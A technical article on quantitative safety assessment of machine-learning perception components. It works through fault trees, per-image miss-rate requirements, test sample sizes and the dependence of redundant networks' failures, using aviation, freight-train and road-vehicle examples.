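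The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service. It also goes no higher than level C, the middle of the five assurance levels, so engineers couldn't use it for the most critical functions. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committees aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due at the end of December 2026, with a report on use cases to follow in June 2027.

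Regulators are also working on guidance. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, opened a new edition of its AI concept paper for comment until August, adding reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues assess a system that helps an aircraft line up with the runway, and look for failure conditions that come from the nature of machine learning.

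### A no-entry sign beside the taxiway

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) works through an aviation case that Pai later revised. A camera on a taxiing aircraft films the ground ahead, and a network checks the images for no-entry signs. If it finds one, the system warns the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the warning. The pilots are supposed to see the sign anyway, so a missing warning counts as a minor condition.

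A simple program collects the network's answers for 12 images and confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection, so the network can miss the sign in up to 6 images. At 30 knots (15.4 m/s), an aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². The system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images, so they are only about a tenth of a second apart.

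Pai's fault tree for a faulty warning contains only OR gates:

faulty warning = warning display fails OR other hardware fails OR network's sign detection fails

Errors in the conventional software of the warning system and the braking controller could also cause a faulty warning, but Pai leaves them out, as the recommended practice requires. The network is therefore a minimal cut set with a single member, so an engineer could not claim that this top event requires more than one failure. Pai calls such a single-channel design the weakest possible, and it is acceptable here only because the pilots are the main safeguard.

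Pai also corrects the earlier tree, in which Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, as if the equipment had stopped working. The warning can also be missing when all the equipment works but the network doesn't recognise the sign.

The network's share of the limit comes from the earlier study, which allows its misses to keep the system from confirming a sign in at most 4 of 10,000 flights. Because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, Dmitriev and colleagues halved this to 2 in 10,000. Pai states the halved figure as a limit per taxi operation, although halving for two signs would normally give a limit per sign. The requirement Pai derives is strict enough to meet the limit under either reading.

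### From 2 in 10,000 to 10% per image

If the system needs 6 detections in 12 images, it fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. Let $p$ be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and assume for now that the images are independent. Any particular pattern with $i$ misses then has probability $p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$, and there are $\binom{12}{i}$ such patterns. The probability of failure is

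$$P(\text{no confirmation}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

With $p$ = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.68 × 10⁻⁵. The other five terms together add only 0.34 × 10⁻⁵. The system would fail to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the limit.

Raising $p$ until the result reaches 2 in 10,000 gives the highest miss rate that the network may have. It depends strongly on how many detections the system demands:

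| Detections needed out of 12 | Misses that prevent confirmation | Highest miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 17.2% |
| 6 | 7 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 6 | 8.3% |

Pai gives slightly higher rates for the outer two rows, 17.7% and 8.7%, taken from a graph. The formula puts both just over the limit. For the middle row, Pai chose a requirement of 10%, which leaves a margin of 2.4 percentage points below 12.4%.

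Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial formula and arrived at 5 detections and a miss rate of up to 19%. For that combination, the binomial formula gives 4 unconfirmed signs in 10,000, which is twice the limit.

A low threshold makes the network's requirements easier to meet, but it also makes it easier for a few false detections to produce a false warning. The calculation does not account for this, since Pai considers only situations with a real sign and assumes a working camera and no similar-looking objects. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they also cover false detections.

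Pai adds a second requirement that no more than 18.7% of the images in any set of 12 may be misses, which means at most two. This limit seems poorly chosen, because a network that misses exactly 10% of independent images would violate it in 11% of approaches, even though the system can confirm a sign with as many as six misses.

### Where the 26,393 test samples come from

Engineers can't observe the true miss rate, only the rate in a test. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the two are likely to be apart. For $\eta$ independent samples and a tolerance $\epsilon$,

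$$P\big(|\text{true rate} - \text{measured rate}| > \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2\eta\epsilon^2}$$

Pai accepts a probability of 0.001 that the measured rate is too far off. The tolerance must be smaller than the gap between the required 10% and the 12.4% at which the system reaches its limit. Pai takes half of that gap, 0.012. Setting the right-hand side to 0.001 and solving for $\eta$ gives

$$\eta \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2 \times 0.012^2} = \frac{7.601}{0.000288} \approx 26{,}393$$

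If the network misses no more than 10% of 26,393 independent images, its true miss rate is almost certainly below 11.2%. Halving that 1.2-point margin would require four times as many images. The inequality behind this bound holds for any distribution, which makes it conservative. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would require about 6,800 images.

These numbers are hard to reach because the images must be independent. Twelve images from the same 1.2 seconds may provide little more evidence than one, so in the worst case engineers need images from 26,393 separate approaches.

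### When the images fail together

The binomial formula also assumes that misses in different images are independent, but if the sun is behind the sign in the first image, it is still there in the twelfth. A network that misses a sign in either all 12 images or none of them can still meet the requirement of 10% misses per image, but the system then fails on 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit.

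The worst case is a network that misses 7 images in some approaches and none in the others, because 7 misses are enough for a failure. At 10% per image, the network misses an average of 1.2 images per approach, enough for a failure in 1.2/7, or 17%, of approaches. To guarantee the limit of 2 in 10,000 whatever the pattern of misses, the requirement would have to be 0.012% per image, over 850 times stricter than Pai's.

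Real networks lie in between, but even a little dependence can push the system over its limit. Suppose low sun affects 1 approach in 100, and the network misses 90% of the images on those approaches and 9% on the rest. Its overall miss rate is 9.8%, so it passes. But the system fails on almost every approach with low sun, which is about 1% of all approaches and 50 times the limit of 1 in 5,000.

Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent, but says the formula is only for setting requirements. Engineers are not allowed to use it to verify that the requirements are met, and have to test the finished system with realistic image sequences. Pai also argues that random misses fall between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is consistently wrong. Any network that does at least as well as the random model and meets the requirements will therefore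 also meet the limit.

This argument is correct but doesn't help much, because a network can meet the per-image requirement and still do far worse than the random model, so the requirement alone doesn't ensure that the system stays within its limit. The requirement isn't necessary either, since a network that always misses the first five images, when the sign is still small, and always finds the sign in the other seven has a miss rate of 42% but never fails to produce a confirmation.

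Pai's first requirement does protect the limit because it restates that limit. The system must fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. To show this directly with 95% confidence, engineers need about 15,000 separate approaches without a failure, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. For the 0.1% risk of error that Pai accepts in the image test, they need about 34,500 approaches. The image test may also need more than 26,000 separate approaches, so it hardly saves any work. The 10% figure is still useful as a target during development, because a team can measure it in an afternoon and learn early if a network is hopeless.

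Direct testing is feasible here because the limit is loose. If the limit were a hundred times stricter, engineers would need 1.5 million approaches without a failure, and they would be much more tempted to multiply per-image rates instead.

### One basic event or several?

Pai gives the network a single basic event in the tree. An analyst could also split it, either by the kind of wrong answer or by the condition that causes it. Suppose engineers record 200,000 approaches, and the system fails to confirm the sign in 30 of them. They look through the recordings and sort the failures by condition:

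| Basic event | Failures | Per 100,000 approaches | If low sun is twice as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun behind the sign | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Glare from wet ground | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Vehicle hides part of the sign | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| No condition that anyone recognises | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Whole network | 30 | 15 | 20 |

The single event in the last row has the big advantage of including the ten failures that nobody can explain and any failure mode the analyst never thought of, as long as it occurred in the test. A tree built from the three named conditions alone would have given 10 in 100,000 instead of 15.

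But the single figure is valid only for the airports and seasons in the test. If the airline moves to an airport where low sun is twice as common, the figure in the tree stays at 15 while the true rate rises to about 20, which is the limit. If the tree has separate events, the analyst can adjust the row for low sun and see the problem. The rows also show where a remedy would help. A sunshade on the camera might remove up to a third of the failures, but an analyst who had only the total would see no remedy except buying a better network.

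Splitting the network into conditions makes each estimate less certain. Thirty failures are compatible with a true average between 20 and 43, a range of roughly a factor of two. The four failures with a hidden sign are compatible with a true average between 1 and 10. If an analyst splits the network into 20 conditions, the estimates for most of them will be almost meaningless.

Splitting failures by the kind of wrong answer is a safer first step, because the list of kinds can be complete. Missed signs and false confirmations belong in different parts of the tree, as Pai notes, since one leads to a missing warning and the other to a needless one. A single error rate for both would overstate each. The analyst can then add the most important conditions below "missed sign", as long as the tree keeps an entry for unexplained failures. Otherwise, any failure mode missing from the list would count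 as having zero probability.

In later work, Pai plans to split the permitted error differently, reserving part for abnormal or disturbed images and the rest for ordinary unfamiliar ones. That would at least keep good results on clean images from masking bad results on images with glare.

### Trees that include the weather

Some engineers have changed the fault tree itself to include conditions. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, by Zeller at Siemens, starts from component fault trees. Each component has its own small tree, with inputs for failures from other components and outputs for failures it passes on. Analysts connect these trees along the system's wiring to build the full tree. They can reuse a camera's tree in the next vehicle, and the camera specialists can draw it themselves.

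Zeller's extension adds a symbol, the deficiency, to these trees. A deficiency is a weakness of a component together with the condition that triggers it. For example, the weakness might be poor detection of dark clothing, and the trigger a pedestrian in dark clothing at night. Deficiencies appear in the tree alongside ordinary faults such as a broken cable. Zeller tried the method on a small rover that uses ultrasonic sensors and a camera with a pedestrian-detection network to brake for obstacles. The top events were a collision and an unintended stop.

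The resulting minimal cut sets combine faults and deficiencies. A hypothetical example is a network that overlooks dark clothing together with an ultrasonic sensor that has a loose connector. This improves on a tree that contains only broken parts, because it shows where no other safeguard would prevent an accident caused by a weakness of the network.

However, the cut sets have no probabilities. Zeller wrote in 2023 that there was no approach yet for quantifying deficiencies. Part of the difficulty is that the symbol combines a condition on the street, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing, with the network's poor detection, and the two need different data. Zeller acknowledges that it is sometimes better to model them separately. An analyst who wants numbers should probably always do so, since the street condition depends on where the vehicle drives, while detection changes with every new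 version of the network.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) first use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to identify the hazards. They then use a quantitative fault tree to derive a target for the network from the safety target for the whole vehicle. The vehicle's target can come from a comparison, such as requiring it to be at least as safe as a vehicle without AI.

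The engineers then work upwards from the network. They need an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use. They also measure how often the network changes its answer when an input changes slightly. If the change is too small to alter the true class, every changed answer is an error, so nobody has to label the altered images by hand. Weighting these error rates by the operational profile gives the probability that the network misclassifies a random input, which the engineers compare with the target from the fault tree.

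This lets engineers recalculate the number for a new area without retesting the network, if they know that area's profile. Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and on a real ground vehicle. The method also gives each region of inputs its own error rate, so a good average can't completely hide a bad region. But the result is a probability per input, like Pai's 10% per image. If a vehicle takes many images of the same object, engineers still need a separate argument about how misses cluster in time.

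### Arrows instead of gates

A standard fault tree assumes that events are independent, but on the road they often are not. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) gives the example of a car with two sensors. One has trouble with small or hidden objects, and the other with dense traffic and large distances. Dense traffic also hides objects, so it affects both sensors, but the fault tree treats "hidden" and "dense traffic" as independent.

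A causal Bayesian network can replace the fault tree. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, not a type of neural network. Each item has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its causes. An AND gate is the special case in which the probability of the output event is one if all its causes occur and zero otherwise. The tables can also contain values between zero and one, such as a 97% probability that a sensor misses a hidden object, and an item can have more than two states, such as sun, cloud, rain and snow.

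To show the difference, Gansch and colleagues calculated how much rarer missed objects would become if one of the conditions never occurred. The data are invented but meant to be realistic.

| Condition removed | Fault tree | Causal Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Small object | 2.8 times rarer | 1.5 times rarer |
| Hidden object | 1.4 times rarer | 1.3 times rarer |
| Dense traffic | Never happens | 3.6 times rarer |
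| Large distance | Never happens | 2.3 times rarer |

In this fault tree, the top event can't occur without dense traffic, so a car kept out of dense traffic has zero probability of missing an object. In the Bayesian network, some misses remain, partly because Gansch and colleagues allowed for small errors at the gates. The Bayesian network's result is much more believable, because the strict gates of a fault tree rule out misses from any cause left off its list of conditions.

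The arrows also help engineers avoid the common mistake of treating a correlation in test data as a cause. In another invented example, a camera network misses fewer objects in bright scenes, but only because brightness and performance both depend on the weather. In any given weather, high brightness makes the network worse. An engineer who relied on the correlation might brighten every image, which would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Adjusting the images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

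Data can't fully replace human judgement in drawing the arrows. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the diagram and to fill in the tables from measurements, because people are bad at estimating probabilities. Like a grid of conditions, the tables grow quickly, and the dangerous combinations are usually the ones with the least data. The method usefully corrects the arithmetic for known conditions, but it doesn't find conditions the experts forget, which are missing from the diagram just as they would be from a fault tree.

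### When nothing is in the way

All of these methods give a probability that the network is wrong, but most wrong answers do no harm. In a fault tree, an accident therefore needs an AND gate whose inputs are the network's failure and a dangerous situation on the road. An analyst who leaves out the second input will require a far lower failure probability from the network than necessary.

In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimated the second input from drone recordings of German motorways. They counted a situation as hazardous when two vehicles would collide within 5 seconds if the one in front braked and the one behind accelerated. At speeds between 100 and 130 km/h, such situations lasted about 4 seconds on average, with about 18 seconds between them. That is roughly 160 an hour, so "hazardous" here describes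 fairly ordinary motorway driving.

One model follows a car from one hazard to the next. If the car overlooks a hazard, the hazard may pass, the car may notice it late, or there may be an accident. The target is one severe accident in 100,000 hours, about the rate for human drivers. The probability of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving was almost 2% when the car overlooked 1 hazard in 10,000, and about 8% when it overlooked 5 in 10,000. The higher probability is equivalent to roughly 0.9 accidents in 100,000 hours, just within the target. The permitted failure probability per hazard is therefore far higher than the permitted accident rate per hour.

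Popov and colleagues give a probability of more than 30% for 1 overlooked hazard in 1,000. That looks too high, because doubling the number of overlooked hazards should roughly double the 8%. The same scaling gives about 80%, or 18 times the target, at 1 in 100, the value they cite for a real perception system.

Harmless traffic therefore masks many failures, but not enough for this system. The amount of masking is also mostly an assumption. In the model, about 1 in 10,000 overlooked hazards leads to an accident. Popov and colleagues had no data for this figure and tried a range of values. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the accident rate would be ten times as high.

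In Popov and colleagues' model, an accident is equally likely whether the car overlooks a hazard briefly or for longer. Changing the duration between 0.8 and 3.2 seconds therefore made no visible difference to safety, but this doesn't support their conclusion that engineers don't need to estimate the duration precisely. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's braking example, an interruption of 1.97 seconds was the difference between a safe stop and a collision.

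The model is more convincing on what happens after the car has recognised a hazard. If the car's response leads to an accident once in a million hazards, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours rises to around 80%. The car recognises almost all of its 160 hazards an hour, so even a very rare error in its response has many chances to cause an accident. A team that works only on the perception network could miss this risk.

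Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, extended the model to distinguish driving through intersections from driving between them, and speeds above 15 m/s from lower speeds. They gave the perception system the same probability of overlooking a hazard in all four cases. Above 15 m/s, its failures contributed most to serious accidents between intersections. At lower speeds, they contributed most to minor accidents at intersections. A single basic event for the network would not show this difference.

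If the network overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000, the 2025 model gives a probability of about 0.1% for a serious accident in 9,100 hours, while scaling up the results of the 2022 model gives about 15%. The two models describe different roads and use different assumptions about what happens after a late detection, but the roughly hundredfold gap is larger than most improvements engineers could hope to make to the network. To narrow the gap, somebody would have to record how often overlooked hazards end in accidents. Popov and colleagues expect car makers to get many of the other numbers from their fleets, but write that accident rates like these might be impossible to measure accurately.

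## Can redundant networks be counted as failing independently?

If one perception network misses 4% of obstacles, multiplying at the AND gate gives a combined miss rate of 0.16% for two such networks and about 4 in a billion for six. As with the compressor's parts, the multiplication is valid only if the networks fail independently, so the analyst has to know how often they miss the same obstacle.

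### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues, who proposed the coupon-collector test, do this multiplication for a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h on ordinary open track. The train has three detection modules with two channels each, and every channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, although the researchers would also accept two differently trained networks.

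A module reports an obstacle if either of its two channels does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The top event, a report of "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present, therefore requires all six channels to miss the obstacle. The limit for this event is 1 in 10 million per hour. Gleirscher and colleagues justify the limit by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

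They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the train meets an obstacle or a degraded image twice a day:

$$P(\text{module misses}) = 0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016$$

$$\text{hazard rate} = \frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

This is almost 300 times lower than the limit. The paper lists a single-module rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its inputs give 0.0016 × 2/24, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The printed figure would fit roughly one event a day. The error doesn't affect the final result, and a single module would be far over the limit with either figure.

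The calculation leaves out false alarms, because the model contains only obstacles and degraded images. Any of the six channels can stop the train, so if each raised a false alarm on 1% of clear stretches, independently of the others, the train would brake unnecessarily on 5.9% of clear stretches.

Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a safeguard only against random hardware faults. They would therefore certify the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that lets analysts count the systematic failures of a trained network. The calculation would then be admissible, but it would still require the six channels to fail independently.

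### What a small common share does

Suppose that a share $\beta$ of each module's failures strikes all three modules at once, and that the rest are independent. Hardware analysts call this share the beta factor. The hazard rate becomes

$$\frac{2}{24}\Big[\beta \times 0.0016 + \big((1-\beta) \times 0.0016\big)^3\Big]$$

| Share of failures common to all modules | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the limit |
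|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 times |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 133 times |

The train stays within its limit only if fewer than about 1 in 1,300 module failures are common to all three modules. Even the beta factor of 1% to 10% that analysts commonly assume for redundant hardware would put the detector at 13 to 133 times the limit.

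The same limit allows all six channels to miss about 1 obstacle in 830,000. An obstacle that no channel can recognise is a minimal cut set with a single member, like the ice in the compressor's pipe. To show with 95% confidence that such obstacles are rare enough, engineers would need about 2.5 million separate encounters without a joint miss. A train that meets two obstacles a day would take over 3,400 years to reach that number.

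For software in general, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. They also argue that subjective arguments are too weak to replace the experiments.

### Comparing pixels instead of errors

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence. For each test image, a program finds the pixels that each channel needed to reach its answer. A chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two quantities are related, then compares the two channels' pixels over many images. If the test finds no relation, they conclude that the channels' errors are independent too. Otherwise, engineers have to retrain the network on other data or change its structure.

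Two channels that rely on different pixels can still fail together. Suppose one channel recognises a fallen tree by its outline and the other by the texture of its bark. At dusk both the outline and the bark fade, and both channels miss the tree. Comparing the pixels could also lead to rejecting a good pair. Two channels that find obstacles reliably will both rely on the part of the image where the obstacle is, so the pixels they use will be related even if the channels never miss the same obstacle.

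Counting the images that both channels miss would be simpler and more relevant. If two independent channels each miss 4% of 10,000 obstacle images, they should have about 16 misses in common. If they have 320 in common, they are not independent. The proposed procedure already runs both channels on the same images, so the count would take almost no extra work.

Such a count can check the 0.16% figure for one module, but not the figure of 4 in a billion for all six channels. Gleirscher and colleagues assume the three modules are independent because their training and software differ.

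They exclude fog, snow and sandstorms from the test because they expect at least one channel to detect that its images are featureless or noisy and stop the train. That is plausible for thick fog. In light fog, the images still show shapes, so this check doesn't stop the train, but every channel may miss more obstacles than usual.

### Why separately built versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how inputs of varying difficulty undermine independence. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a version fails on input $x$ if a randomly chosen team built it. Two teams that work separately both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

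$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The probability that both versions fail is the squared mean of the difficulty plus its variance. An analyst who assumes independence would put only the squared mean in the fault tree, which is correct only if all inputs are equally hard, so that the variance is zero. The versions fail independently on any particular input, but the next input is unknown. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to have failed as well.

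Suppose 5% of obstacle images are so hard that each channel misses 80% of them, and no channel misses any of the others. Each channel then misses 4% of obstacles overall, as in the freight-train calculation.

| Channels that all miss | If independent | With 5% hard images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.0064% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.0000004% | 1.3% |

Two channels both miss 3.2% of obstacles, which is 20 times the rate expected if they failed independently. With the other four channels added, all six still miss 1.3%, and the train exceeds its limit by a factor of about 11,000.

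Milder variation does much less harm. If every channel misses 2% of one half of the obstacles and 6% of the other half, the average is again 4%. All six channels then miss the same obstacle 2.3 times in 100 million, which is nearly six times the rate expected if they failed independently but still a fiftieth of the limit. The danger comes from a small group of very hard inputs, which an average miss rate doesn't reveal.

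The formula gives an average over all the pairs of versions that teams might build, so a particular pair can do better or worse than that average. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software*, the result still means that the simple probability models that have had some success with hardware cannot be used for diverse software.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

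In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from one specification, and a voter compares their outputs. If the programs fail independently and rarely, the probability that a majority fails drops exponentially as the number of programs grows.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson defend the best-known test of this idea, which they presented in 1985 and published in full in January 1986. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), twenty-seven programmers at two universities wrote the same program, the Launch Interceptor Program, without communicating with one another.

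Each version then went through a million tests. The versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the program in the experiment. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the result, and Knight and Leveson replied that some of them had misdescribed the experiment.

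The experiment shows that developing versions separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. Redundancy can still help, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites later work by Hatton, who found useful gains from using several versions even when they are not independent. It also cites Bishop, who traced many of the faults shared between versions to gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Training labels can cause shared faults in neural networks in a similar way. If labelers never mark a person lying on the track as an obstacle, every network trained on their labels learns to ignore such a person.

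### How much do vision networks' errors overlap?

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They measured the share of objects on which at least one detector was right, counting false alarms, missed objects and misclassified objects as errors. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the share on which all the detectors were wrong. The last column is calculated for independent versions that are each wrong as often as the first.

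| Versions | Different networks, one camera | One network, different cameras | Independent versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% | 0.03% |

Adding different networks helps more than adding cameras. But the fifth network lowers the joint error rate only from 5.0% to 4.4%, as one would expect if some objects are hard for every network.

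How often two networks fail together also depends on which networks are paired. Two closely related detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, were both wrong on 14.5% of objects, at least 4 times the rate expected if they failed independently. FCOS and SSD, which have very different designs, were both wrong on 7.1%, at least 1.8 times the expected rate. High error rates limit these ratios. Two detectors that are each wrong 19% of the time can't exceed a ratio of about 5, even if they make exactly the same errors, while two that are each wrong 4% of the time could reach 25.

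*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a different measure for voting among programs: the actual gain from voting divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. This ratio is less useful for safety. It is 77% for the five networks in the table, even though all five are wrong together about 160 times as often as independence predicts.

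Networks also fail together on real images more often than chance would predict. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five networks to diagnose skin lesions and found 823 images that all five got wrong. To estimate how many would occur by chance, they shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, keeping its error rate the same. After shuffling, there were usually between 0 and 3 images that all five got wrong. Engineers could easily apply this test to the channels of an obstacle detector.

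Cino and colleagues also asked six experienced dermatologists to diagnose 190 of the difficult images and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly. Their diagnoses were correct for 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others. So part of the difficulty was in the images themselves, some of which were blurred. If a picture lacks the necessary detail, adding another network that is given the same picture won't help much.

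*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten kinds of model on an aerial image of farmland that records 204 wavelengths for each pixel. The models included older methods that aren't neural networks, such as random forests. All ten misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. If ten models each got a third of the pixels wrong independently, the expected number misclassified by all ten would be less than one.

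On those 1,779 pixels, 83% of the wrong answers confused one type of land cover with another that has a similar spectrum. Because the result comes mostly from one hard distinction in one scene, it may be a poor guide to how often other kinds of error overlap. It does show that very different algorithms can fail together if they get the same data.

More accurate models' errors overlapped at least as much as those of less accurate ones. In the farmland image, two models' errors overlapped by 47% on average, and by 54% among the four strongest models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models also had more strongly correlated errors, which matters if engineers use them as decision networks. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

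In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, however, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found that the errors of image networks correlated only weakly with those of other model types, although image networks of similar design made strongly correlated errors. They trained all the models on the same 2,000 small photographs. The experiment is only a rough guide, because they used 500 test images and deliberately left the models unoptimised. Even a weak correlation would matter for the freight train. If two channels each miss 4% of obstacles and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, they both miss 0.54% of obstacles, more than three times the 0.16% expected if they failed independently.

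### Votes weighted by an FMEA

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) uses an FMEA to weight each network's vote. The researchers gave every possible confusion between two signs a severity score of 0, 1 or 10, and multiplied it by how often each network made that confusion in a test to get its risk. Networks with a lower total risk got larger weights. The system then multiplied the networks' confidence scores by these weights and chose the sign with the highest sum.

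With three networks and about 6,300 test images, this system made 11 severe errors. A majority vote made 17, as did the best single network. Adding the confidence scores without weights resulted in 14, so the FMEA accounts for only three of the six errors avoided. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the majority vote, because Gao and colleagues used the weakest network's answer when all three disagreed.

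One of Gao and colleagues' results can't be right. In another variant, each of the three networks casts a single weighted vote. The best network has a weight of 0.573, more than the other two combined, so it always wins, and the system should perform exactly like that network. But they report 16 severe errors and 97.13% accuracy for the system, and 17 severe errors and 98.13% accuracy for the network.

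The severity ratings also need review. Mistaking a stop sign for a general danger sign is rated 0, meaning no safety risk, although a car that makes this mistake may not stop. Since the ratings set the weights, an error in the FMEA worksheet affects how the car classifies signs.

The idea is still good, because it uses knowledge about consequences that a plain majority vote leaves out. But it doesn't give an analyst a probability for the AND gate. All three networks were trained on the same images, and Gao and colleagues don't report how often all three were wrong together.

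### A beta factor for networks

Nobody seems to have published a beta factor for neural networks that an analyst could simply look up. The overlap measurements do allow a rough estimate. For two versions that each fail with probability $p$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

Solving this for the pairs that Nagao and Machida tested, and assuming that both members of a pair are wrong equally often, gives these values:

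| Pair | Both wrong | Estimated beta factor |
|---|---|---|
| One network, two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% | 79% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 76% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 25% |

Even the lowest value is more than 300 times the 0.075% that is tolerable for the freight train. The estimates aren't suitable for use in a fault tree, because they come from one simulated town and from detectors that are wrong far more often than a safety system should be. They also count false alarms as errors. Two detectors probably share false alarms less often than misses, so the figures for misses alone could be higher.

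A single beta factor also suits networks less well than hardware, because the right value depends on where the vehicle operates. Suppose each of two networks misses 80% of hard obstacles and 1% of the others. If 1% of obstacles are hard, the second network misses 36% of the obstacles that the first one misses. If 5% are hard, it misses 65% of them. A beta factor measured on a sunny line would therefore be too low for the same networks on a line with frequent fog.

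### Different sensors and conventional programs

Independence isn't the best that engineers can hope for. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the Eckhardt–Lee model to versions that teams build with deliberately different methods. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the difficulties of an input for methods A and B, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

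The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that forced diversity can therefore, in theory, make joint failure less likely than it would be if the failures were independent.

The best argument for combining a camera with radar or LiDAR is that the sensors may find different obstacles hard to detect. Suppose a camera channel misses 80% of one group of obstacles, which makes up 5% of the total, a radar channel misses 80% of another group of the same size, and neither misses anything else. If the groups don't overlap, the channels never miss the same obstacle. If a tenth of the camera's hard obstacles are also hard for the radar, and the channels miss these independently, both miss 0.32% of all obstacles. That is twice the 0.16% expected if the channels failed independently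 across all obstacles, but a tenth of the 3.2% for two cameras with the same hard group.

The benefit depends on how much the groups overlap. Darkness affects a camera but not a radar. A small, distant object gives a camera few pixels, LiDAR few points and radar a weak echo, so it is hard for all three to detect. The sensors may also share weaknesses unrelated to physics. For example, if people label LiDAR scans by looking at the matching camera images, an object that nobody can see in the images will be missing from both sets of labels.

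Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and LiDAR to the train, but they have no measurements of how far these sensors or their conventional image-processing channel would reduce joint misses. Unlike a second network, a hand-written image-processing program avoids errors that come from training data, but it still depends on a camera, so darkness and glare can affect both channels. The farmland experiment doesn't show how much such a program would help, because even the older methods there learned from the same examples as the neural networks.

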